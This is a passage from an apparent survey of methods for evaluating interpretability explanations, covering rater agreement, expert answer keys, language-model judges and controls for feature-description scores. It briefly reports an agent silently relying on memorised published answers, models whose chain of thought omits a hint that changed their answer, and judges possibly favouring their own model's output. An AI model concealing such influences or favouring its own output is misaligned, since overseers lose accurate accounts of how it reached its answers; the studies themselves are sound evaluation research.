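Shen and colleagues support their labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the subject. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators reached these figures after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they could not resolve, so some of the agreement comes from the procedure. But even perfect agreement between raters working independently would not establish that their labels were right.

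Suppose two raters separately judge 100 explanations, of which 30 are true. They approve the same 80 and reject the same 20, so their kappa is 1.

| | True explanations | False explanations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters approve | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Both raters reject | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters approve 80% of the true explanations (24 of 30) and 80% of the false ones (56 of 70). The likelihood ratio is 1, so an explanation has a 30% chance of being true whether they approve it or reject it. They judge 38 explanations correctly, while someone who rejected all 100 without reading them would judge 70 correctly. This could happen if both raters responded to writing quality and the true explanations were no better written than the false ones.

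In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure its reports are true. The copies match because they came off the same press. Hiring more raters is a similarly poor check on an explanation if they all share the same mistaken idea of how the model works.

Disagreement between raters is more informative than agreement, because when two raters give opposite verdicts on an explanation, one of them must be wrong. Two raters who disagree on 40% of cases therefore cannot average more than 80% accuracy. This makes measuring agreement an easy way to find out that a rating task is not working. Statistical models can sometimes estimate raters' error rates from their patterns of agreement, but they need assumptions about how those errors are related.

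### Expert explanations as an answer key

Experts who have run experiments on a model have much better evidence than someone who only reads its output, so their published explanations seem a promising standard for judging other explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tried this with six published circuit analyses. A circuit is a group of a model's internal parts that together carry out a task. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave someone a drink, and has to work out that he gave it to Mary. Most of the parts are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

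The researchers built an AI agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran its own experiments on each part and explained what the part does. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the experts' descriptions, and the agent scored a point if the match was right. By this measure, the agent seemed competitive with the experts, as did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in one go. On closer examination, both the experts' descriptions and the comparison with them had problems.

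The experts had labelled one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends mainly to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples from a general text collection, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

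The label might still be accurate for the kind of sentence the experts studied, but someone using it as the answer key would have rejected a more accurate explanation of the head's wider behaviour. In a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, the experts had described a large group of heads as fetching the right object. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples and found that some of the heads did not behave as described.

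The agent may also have memorised some of the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles. GPT-5 recalled parts of the circuit too. An agent that repeats a published explanation will match the answer key even if the explanation is wrong, so the match is not independent evidence for the explanation. The problem was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms. Claude did not recall the study of objects in boxes, but it often guessed a mechanism broadly similar to the published one from a single example.

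The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones in increasing proportions to test whether it used its evidence at all. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled share passed 70%, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. Accuracy barely fell at lower shares, perhaps because the agent was relying on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

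Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no expert explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The test swaps the learned numbers that determine where each head looks, and separately the ones that determine what it passes on. It then averages the two effects:

distance between two heads = ½ × (change from swapping where they look + change from swapping what they pass on)

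Each change is measured by comparing the model's next-token predictions before and after the swap, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, then measures whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. Across five circuits, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The two AI systems' groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to be closer to the experts' groupings.

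This test relies on neither raters nor published answers, but it can certify only that certain heads belong together. The score would stay the same if someone kept the groups and replaced every description with nonsense. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

### Rewarding explanations for looking right

A standard that is easier to obtain is the set of input parts that people say they would rely on. An explanation scores well on plausibility if it highlights the same parts. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most popular criterion.

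An older experiment shows why human judgement can be the wrong standard. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied scores for how much each input word influenced a model's answer. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then blanked out the questions. BERT gave the same answer in 64% of cases. People would mark the question as essential, but an accurate explanation of this model would often have to give it little weight, and would therefore score lower when compared with human judgement.

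Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should reveal what is there whether or not the observer expected it. They also argue that rewarding plausibility does harm even when explanations are reasonably faithful, because models make mistakes and a method chosen for producing convincing explanations will produce them for wrong answers too. In one of their studies, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans with help from an AI system, which highlighted the areas behind its answer. The doctors rated from 0 to 10 how well these areas matched their own clinical judgement. The average was 6.5 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.8 when it did not.

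Jin and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept the AI's answer. But some doctors would have reached the same answer anyway, and doctors who already agreed with the AI may have rated its explanation more generously.

Suppose a doctor adopts an AI's answer whenever the explanation seems convincing, which happens in 70% of cases. Working alone, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If explanations are just as convincing for wrong answers as for right ones, the pair will be right in 87% of cases (0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 80%). Whatever the acceptance rate, the result stays between 80% and 90%, so the doctor and the AI together cannot beat the AI alone.

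Jin and colleagues prove this in general for a simplified setting in which the user either adopts the AI's answer or decides independently. Users can do better only if explanations look more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong, and rewarding plausibility in every case does not create that difference.

Ju and colleagues also describe traps in tests that use no human answers. Many researchers score an explanation by removing the words it marks as important and measuring how much the model's output changes. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods with such tests. The best method depended on whether they deleted the words, replaced them with likely alternatives or put blanks in their place, because each method did best under the test that most resembled it. They conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank methods. That seems right for rankings, but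 each edit still shows how the model responds to a specific change, and a certificate can state which edit the tester made.

The remaining trap Ju and colleagues describe is rejecting an explanation method because it gives different explanations for two similar sentences that get the same answer. The model may have reached that answer in different ways. They built a model that selects some words from a short film review and then judges the review from those words alone. By changing 10% of the words in a review, they could make the model select an entirely different set for 32% of the reviews and still give the same verdict. A rater who expects similar inputs to have similar explanations could wrongly mark down an accurate one.

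### What raters can judge

Raters are the right people to judge what a text says, such as whether a model's reasoning mentions an applicant's religion. They can also tell whether an explanation is specific enough to test. The label "previous-token head" implies where the head will attend, so 150 examples could provide evidence against it. A description such as "helps the model to process context" is compatible with almost any result.

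Usefulness also depends on people, and Jin and colleagues regard experiments with users as the gold standard for measuring it. Researchers can compare users' decisions with and without an explanation, or count how many of the AI's mistakes or biases users find. Such studies are slow and expensive, and can cover only a few methods and cases. The objection Jacovi and Goldberg raised with their imaginary highlighting system also applies here, since an explanation can improve decisions without describing how the model works.

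Specialists can notice when an explanation conflicts with what they know. A neurosurgeon who sees a highlighted area well away from the tumour has good reason to object, but cannot tell from the image whether the explanation is wrong or the model relied on the wrong area. To find out, someone has to change that area of the scan and check whether the model's output changes. In the loan example, a rater who calls explanation B absurd is right that a postcode is a bad reason to refuse a loan, but the auditor's edits suggest that the model uses it anyway. The bank should therefore fix the model and keep the explanation.

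## Using language models as judges of explanations

People's ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge instead. It can read thousands of explanations in the time a person needs for a few, but it usually sees the same text a human rater would. The value of its verdict depends on the question it answers and on what else the researchers show it.

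### Setting up a judge

A judge model needs no special training. Researchers write a prompt that contains the text to be judged, a criterion and the answer format. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, the judge may score one text at a time, compare two or rank a list. It may work with or without a reference answer, and it may return a score alone or a score with reasons.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model judge to rate explanations of conventional machine-learning models. The prompt gives the judge a role, such as data scientist or end user, and describes the task, the type of model, the prediction and the explanation. The judge rates the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. In one illustrative case, a model has classified a tumour as benign, and the explanation names mean radius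 and mean texture as the two most influential measurements. The judge, in the role of an end user, gives the explanation 5 for clarity and 3 for faithfulness.

The prompt gives the judge enough information to rate clarity but not faithfulness, which depends on how the model's prediction changes when the radius or texture changes. The faithfulness rating of 3 therefore measures how faithful the explanation seems. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, but a person reading the same material would lack the same information, so the correlation supports the clarity ratings much better than the faithfulness ratings. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues do not treat the judge's ratings as a direct substitute for human assessment.

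### What agreement with raters can establish

Social scientists call this kind of check convergent validity, meaning that a new measure gains support if it correlates with an already validated one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* objects that the human ratings have often not been validated themselves. It gives the example of SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies validated judge models against those scores but used different scales, defined fluency differently, or did not define it. Judge models also tend to mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a good correlation may not reflect the quality the researchers meant to measure.

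Even when ratings are carefully collected, a judge model's agreement with the raters may not reflect its accuracy. The two imaginary raters in the previous section always agreed with each other but judged only 38 out of 100 explanations correctly. A judge model that copied them would have a Cohen's kappa of 1. A judge that was always right would agree with them in 38 cases, exactly as many as expected by chance, and have a kappa of 0. Choosing the judge that agreed more with the raters would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

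The human check in *RouterInterp* is sounder because it tests the judge on a reading task. The judge decided whether a highlighted word in a passage fitted a description of when the model uses a particular sub-network. On 150 examples, the judge agreed with people 86% of the time (kappa 0.60), while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time (kappa 0.49). The difference is not statistically significant. The model's recorded choice of sub-network then determined whether the description's prediction was correct, so nobody had to rate that.

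In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had an answer key for the explanations themselves. They used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as one that reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The programs determine what each of the 163 parts they studied is supposed to do. An AI agent experimented on each part and described it. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the description with the key and scored it wrong, partly correct or correct. The researchers kept the lower of the two scores.

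In the letter-counting network, for example, the agent said that one part computes the running fraction by attending mainly to the positions of "x". The part does compute the fraction, but it attends equally to all earlier positions. A reader without the program would have had no reason to doubt the agent's description.

Two people repeated the judges' work on a sample of 10 networks, with these kappas:

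| What was assessed | Judges and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a part | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Description of the network's whole task | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Soundness of the agent's plan for testing its hypothesis | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Khan and colleagues did not adopt the judges' scores for the last quality as an official measure, and used people's ratings for their main comparison of plans. The key describes what a part does, but not whether an experiment would test a claim about it. For instance, switching off a part can show that the network needs it, but not how the part works.

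The judges of these plans would have met the standard that *RouterInterp* applied to its judge, since they agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. That standard is easy to meet when people disagree this much. A certificate that reports a judge's agreement with raters should therefore also report how well the raters agreed with each other and whether they could have known the answer.

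### When a true reason does not help

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) compared judges' verdicts with an answer that a program can compute. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. This explanation is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the housing authority will still refuse it because of the home.

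The study calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, would reverse the decision. To compute this, a program lists every minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal. If these sets are R₁, R₂, … Rₖ, and C is the set of cited facts that the person may change, then:

the explanation is recourse-valid if and only if C shares at least one fact with every Rᵢ

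If C contains no fact from one of the sets, that set still guarantees a refusal whatever else changes. The unchanged facts no longer guarantee a refusal once C contains at least one fact from every set. In the housing case, the sets are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails, while one that cites both facts passes.

Arunkumar V applied this test to seven rule systems. They cover access to documents and code, checks on software deployments, and eligibility for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of them, almost no refusal with two or more reasons could be reversed by acting on just one. In the seventh, the reasons share a fact, so acting on any one of them is enough to reverse the refusal. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations in all. Under the standard prompt, 17,859 explanations of refusals with several reasons stated at least one reason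 in full. In 37% of these, a person who acted on the explanation would still have been refused.

Three judge models each read 2,800 explanations, along with the case, the rules and the decision. They gave ratings from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing those facts and nothing else would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall.

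The study uses the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separate recourse-valid explanations from invalid ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation is rated higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two valid explanations are rated 5 and 4, and two invalid ones are rated 4 and 2. The valid explanation is rated higher in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

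| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC: are the reasons true? | AUROC: would acting on them work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges' errors only partly explain the low figures for the first question. Exact measures of whether the cited reasons were correct had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.49 on the same kind of refusal, so even a perfect judge of correctness could not have identified the explanations that would help. The judges were also lenient. Their ratings of whether the reasons were true barely distinguished explanations that stated a rule's actual ground for refusal from those that did not (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56).

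The quality ratings look almost as useful as the answers about acting on the explanation, but this is partly because the quality question came right after that one. When GPT-6 Luna answered one question at a time on 700 of the explanations, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89 for quality but stayed at about 0.97 for the outcome question. Researchers who want to know what a question measures should therefore ask it separately.

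Qwen3.8-27B remained unreliable even with a better question, reaching only 0.67 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Arunkumar V could tell the strong judge from the weak one only because the exact answers were available. Those answers depend on another model, which extracted the cited facts from each explanation. The resulting verdicts agreed with the author's hand labelling in 95% of 200 explanations.

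Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because it requires only that some suitable change exists. In a separate test, three models told people what they would need to change. Even when the explanation was recourse-valid, following its advice exactly worked only 59% to 64% of the time.

The explanations in the study cover the decisions of written rule systems, not the internal workings of a language model. GPT-6 Luna was given the rules and could work out the effect of a change from them. A judge assessing explanation A in the loan example has no rules to read, because the bank's model has none written down. Results for Gemma-4-31B suggest how much access to the rules matters. When it wrote explanations with the rules available, 97% were recourse-valid, compared with 58% without them. For public housing, the figure fell from 100% to 15%. The AUROC of 0.97 is therefore evidence that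 a strong model can reason from stated rules, but it gives little reason to trust the model's guesses about another model's unstated rules.

### Admitting a cause and having one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a judge to check whether models disclose that they followed a hint. A model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The model always chooses its most probable next word, so if it switches to the hinted answer, the hint caused the switch. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, then reads the model's chain of thought and decides whether it says that the hint influenced the answer.

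Running the model with and without the hint shows whether the hint caused the change, so the judge only has to determine whether the text contains an admission of this. Human labels are a suitable standard for that, as they were for mentions of religion in Arcuschin and colleagues' study. Zaman and Srivastava labelled by hand 100 cases in which the answer had changed. The judge was right in 80% of them. Its precision, the share of its "yes" verdicts that were correct, was 36%, and its recall, the share of actual admissions it found, was 31%.

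These rates imply that 16 of the 100 texts acknowledged the hint's influence. The table adds a second judge, GPT-4o, which the researchers tested on the same cases, and a hypothetical judge that always answers "no".

| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions found, out of 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 84 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% | 84% |
| Precision | 36% | 80% | undefined |
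| Recall | 31% | 25% | 0% |

Always answering "no" would have been more accurate than gpt-oss-20b and only three points less accurate than GPT-4o. When one answer is much more common than the other, a nearly useless judge can look good on a certificate that reports only accuracy.

The judge did better on the overall rate than on individual texts. It found no admission in 86 of the 100 texts, close to the correct figure of 84, because the 9 admissions it reported wrongly nearly offset the 11 it missed. It could therefore have given a fair estimate of how often models stay silent about hints, but it was a poor guide to whether a model had done so in a particular answer. The errors might not cancel in another set of texts.

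Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. When they replaced such chains of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so the written reasoning had influenced some of the answers. They also sampled many answers to the same question. For one small model and the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples would mention the hint's influence was close to 90%, but more sampling made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

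An omission is different from a false statement. But an explanation that leaves out a factor that changed the answer is still a serious problem for a certifier, even if the model might have mentioned the factor on another attempt.

### Finding planted errors

Judges may also have to assess whether the reasoning in a text is coherent. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions to mathematics problems, all with steps that people had marked as correct. In each solution, they replaced one step from the middle with a plausible but illogical version written by a language model. Judges then assessed either the altered step, given the steps before it, or the whole solution, in which they had to locate the error. They also assessed the original versions, which shows how often they raised false alarms.

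| Judge | Altered step flagged | Correct step flagged | Altered solution flagged | Correct solution flagged | Error located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% | 68% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps but also rejected nearly three times as many correct ones as either of the other judges. For o4-mini, the likelihood ratio of a flag was about 9 when it checked one step (92% / 10.4%). The ratio fell to about 2.3 when it searched the whole solution, even though it flagged a slightly larger share of errors. A judge checking long reasoning would therefore do better to check one step at a time.

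The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle section, the judges still gave the solutions average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. The reference scores averaged 2.2. GPT-4.1 assigned these after seeing the deleted steps, and no person checked them, so they are a weaker standard than the planted errors.

All three judges are older than those in Arunkumar V's study, and newer models may well do better. But the errors that o4-mini missed tended to be in steps with fewer mathematical symbols, and most explanations of a model's behaviour are ordinary prose, which gives a judge less to verify.

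Mittal and Arike's test of "causality" is a test of logic, checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones. They inserted errors into completed solutions, so the altered steps could not have influenced the answers. A judge that found every error would have shown only that it could detect mistakes in written reasoning.

### Do judges favour their own output?

Earlier research that Khan and colleagues cite found that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it. This matters when a company uses its own model both to write explanations and to judge them. A fairer test of favouritism than a high score is whether the judge scores its own model family's output higher than another judge does, after allowing for how strict each judge is in general. A high score alone could also mean that the judge is lenient with everyone or that the explanation is good.

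Khan and colleagues provide the figures for such a comparison. These are the shares of descriptions of a network's whole task that each judge accepted:

| Judge | GPT-5.4's descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions | Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 77% | 90% |

The GPT and Gemini judges were equally strict with Claude's descriptions, but each accepted five or six percentage points more of its own model's descriptions than the other judge did, a difference of about five of the 84 tasks. Both judges ranked the models in the same order. The pattern did not appear in the descriptions of individual parts, where the GPT judge was stricter with GPT's output than the Gemini judge was. Khan and colleagues reasonably conclude that a judge's own model had no consistent advantage. Keeping the lower of the two scores also prevents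 either judge from raising a result on its own.

In Arunkumar V's study, excluding the explanations each judge had written itself changed no AUROC by more than 0.005. Mittal and Arike looked for signs that GPT-4.1 benefited from having written the reference completeness scores. On average, o4-mini's scores were closer to the references than GPT-4.1's, but this is only mildly reassuring because OpenAI makes both models.

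None of these studies was designed to measure self-preference, and the judges worked from written rules, reference descriptions or a fixed rubric. Favouritism could be stronger when a judge works without such guidance. Comparing judges with each other would also not reveal any preference they share.

### Which question to ask

A judge is most useful when the answer can be found in the material it reads. Each question then needs its own check:

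| Question for the judge | What to check the judge against |
|---|---|
| Does the text say that the hint influenced the answer? | Careful readers' labels, with enough examples of both answers |
| Does this description match the known function of the part? | People's comparisons of the same pairs |
| Does this step follow from the earlier ones? | Planted errors and unaltered steps |
| Under these written rules, would this change reverse the decision? | A program that applies the rules |
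| What does this explanation predict if one detail changes? | Readers' interpretations of the same explanation |

An auditor checking an explanation of a language model's behaviour should usually ask the judge what the explanation predicts. Suppose the explanation says that a bank's model rejected a loan application because of low income. If the auditor asks whether this is true, the judge can only rely on its idea of how lenders decide. The auditor should instead ask what the explanation predicts for the same application with a higher income, then run that application through the bank's model to check the prediction.

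## Checking a score against controls that ignore the explanation

Researchers already ask models, on a large scale, to predict when a feature inside a language model will activate, given a description of that feature. The score measures how well the predictions match the recorded activations, as in OpenAI's study of GPT-2's neurons.

The recorded activations remove part of the circularity, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the description. But people still choose the test passages and how to present them, and those choices can reveal the answers. As a control, researchers repeat the scoring with the description missing, shuffled or about a meaningless target, and see whether the score falls.

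### How a description gets its score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description based on up to 15 of the passages in which the feature was most active. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and 100 test passages, 50 of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

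This is a version of detection, one of three common scoring methods:

| Method | What the scorer sees | What the scorer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The description and a passage | How active is the feature on each token? |
| Detection | The description and a passage | Does the feature respond to anything in this passage? |
| Fuzzing | The description and a passage with some tokens marked | Are the marked tokens what the description is about? |

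The usual score for simulation is the correlation between recorded activations (a) and predicted ones (p), taken over all the tokens in all the passages:

r = Σ(a − mean a)(p − mean p) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(p − mean p)²]

The score is a correlation, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a prediction unrelated to the activations scores about 0. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, because only the pattern matters. Suppose a passage has five tokens with activations of 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 6, 4 and 0. The score is 0.92. But a rule that always predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest would score 0.97 without using any description, because the highest activation in this passage happens to be on the middle token.

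Detection and fuzzing have yes-or-no answers, which researchers often score by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages answered "yes" + share of non-activating passages answered "no")

If a test has 20 activating passages and 5 others, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5.

### Describing a model that has learned nothing

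*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a good score shows that a model has learned the concept in the description. The test used models that could not have learned any concepts: Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whose parameters had been replaced with random ones. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

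In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's input with noise, so the scorer was not simply approving everything. They used fresh noise for every token so that no word had a consistent effect on the model.

A randomised model, by contrast, still converts a word into the same numbers each time the word appears. One of its features can therefore respond reliably to "river", and it is correct to describe the feature that way. Heap and colleagues found that features in randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained models responded to a wider range, especially in later layers. The high scores were probably not mistakes, but they supported only claims about when the features were active, not the claim that the model had learned something in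 training.

The gap between trained and randomised models was wider for the smaller Pythia models. Heap and colleagues consider the scores useful but insufficient, and recommend that researchers routinely compare against a randomised model.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. In one baseline, each direction had to stay close to a random starting point throughout training. The chance that any of the 73,728 starting points lies that close to a given direction in the 2,304-dimensional space is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The autoencoder is therefore very unlikely to have found the model's own directions. The descriptions still scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder.

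This result is less damaging to the descriptions than it looks, because the encoder could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what the descriptions are about. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Among the normally trained features, the share must have been at least about two-thirds, because the average score was 0.90. So randomising what the score measures did lower it. But a high score cannot show that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses, which is what many researchers want to claim.

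The interpretability scores come from a single training run, so a difference as small as 0.03 could be due to chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

### Getting the answers without the description

Neither experiment tested whether the scorer needed the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this with simple rules that ignore both the description and the words of the passage. The rules use only facts about how the test was built, such as which tokens are marked.

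Many of the scores in the study come from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of features and their test results. Its fuzzing tests for the small model GPT-2 have 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the software marks some at random. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up.

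That average includes weakly active tokens, which get no mark in the activating passages, so the non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones 1.9. In one test, every non-activating passage has two marks and every activating passage has one, so anyone who counts the marks can get all 25 answers right.

Chen turned this into a rule that outputs "yes" unless a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to non-activating passages. Across 1,001 stored tests of 500 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

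The rule has an advantage because it is given the number. Chen also tried a rule that doesn't need the number and answers "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the test. On 500 further features, this rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with a public version of the software. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the passages in every test, which suggests that it is accurate.

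The middle-token rule from the five-token example works on real data too. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages around the point of highest activity, and 91% of the activating passages peak on the middle token. Always predicting activity only there gives an average correlation of 0.73.

The success of these rules does not mean that the language models used the same clues. To test this, Chen gave each non-activating passage the marks of an activating one, so that counting marks could no longer tell them apart. The mark-counting rule's score fell to about 0.5. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001, so it had evidently not been counting marks.

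The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, is less reassuring, because the model accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Such passages may be harder to judge, but the difference for Llama was only 4 points.

### The explanation-free baseline

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if it meets two conditions:

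score with the real description > best score of any explanation-free rule

score with a shuffled description ≤ best score of any explanation-free rule

A shuffled description belongs to a different feature. Every score has to come from the same test items. Researchers should choose the rules beforehand, because anyone who tries enough rules afterwards will find one that does well by luck.

The comparison with the real description rules out scores that could have come from how the test was built. The comparison with a shuffled description checks that the scorer's lead depends on what this particular description says. A scorer with a general sense of which words in a text are unusual might do equally well with any description.

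Chen also used ordinary web text to build a test without the position clue. For each of 49 features, the test has five passages that activate the feature, with the peak at a random position, and five random passages. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers instead of writing text. The table shows the two conditions applied to this test and to the stored fuzzing tests. The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, and the others are correlations.

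| Test and scorer | Real description | Best explanation-free rule | Shuffled description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fuzzing tests, language models | 0.838 | 0.969 | not needed |
| Web text, Jev | 0.331 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Web text, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

The stored fuzzing scores fail this check because a rule that ignores the descriptions scores 0.131 higher. The descriptions may still be right, and the test with swapped marks suggests that Llama 3.1 70B did not need the clue. But if a certificate gives only the figure 0.838, its reader cannot tell whether the descriptions are right.

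Jev passes because its score is 0.316 higher than the best rule's, and the whole lead disappears when the descriptions are shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B narrowly fails if the conditions are taken literally, because its shuffled score is 0.004 too high. This excess is almost certainly noise, since Llama did better with the real description than with a shuffled one for 41 of the 49 features. A certifier should therefore apply the conditions with a margin of error.

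Passing shows that the descriptions carry some information about when the features are active, but they may still be poor descriptions. A correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activations.

A simulation score also doesn't show whether the scorer predicted which words activate a feature or only which passages do. On the web text, a predictor given each passage's true average activation, but nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.166. Chen calculated that 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from differences between tokens within a passage, and only 0.045 from differences between passages.

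This matters more for the GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI published in 2023. On a sample of 400, GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160, while a prediction based only on the passage averages would have scored 0.288. Predicting activity throughout the first five passages in each file and none elsewhere would have scored 0.227, because OpenAI listed the most active passages first. GPT-4 could not have exploited that order because it did not see it, but a score of 0.160 on such data still does not show that the scorer could pick out the right words. Chen recommends that researchers report the part of the score that comes from within passages.

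### Levels and rankings

Researchers often care less about a score's level than about which feature or autoencoder scores higher. A clue that raised every score equally would not change this ranking.

Chen tested whether the position clue had distorted the ranking of 49 features. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on web text and 0.51 with the middle-token rule's scores. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, these correlations did not show that the clue had changed the ranking. Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's passages (0.478) than on web text (0.331), but after a further experiment Chen attributed the difference to the passages' shorter length.

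The reassurance is limited because nobody knows how well this test would detect a distorted ranking in real data. Chen added an artificial clue for about half the features and repeated the test 200 times, and it never flagged a problem. However, the clue had barely changed the ranking, so there was little to detect. Chen therefore concludes only that the levels of these scores reveal little about the explanations. The study does not show that published rankings are wrong.

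There is a separate reason to be wary of the rankings. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

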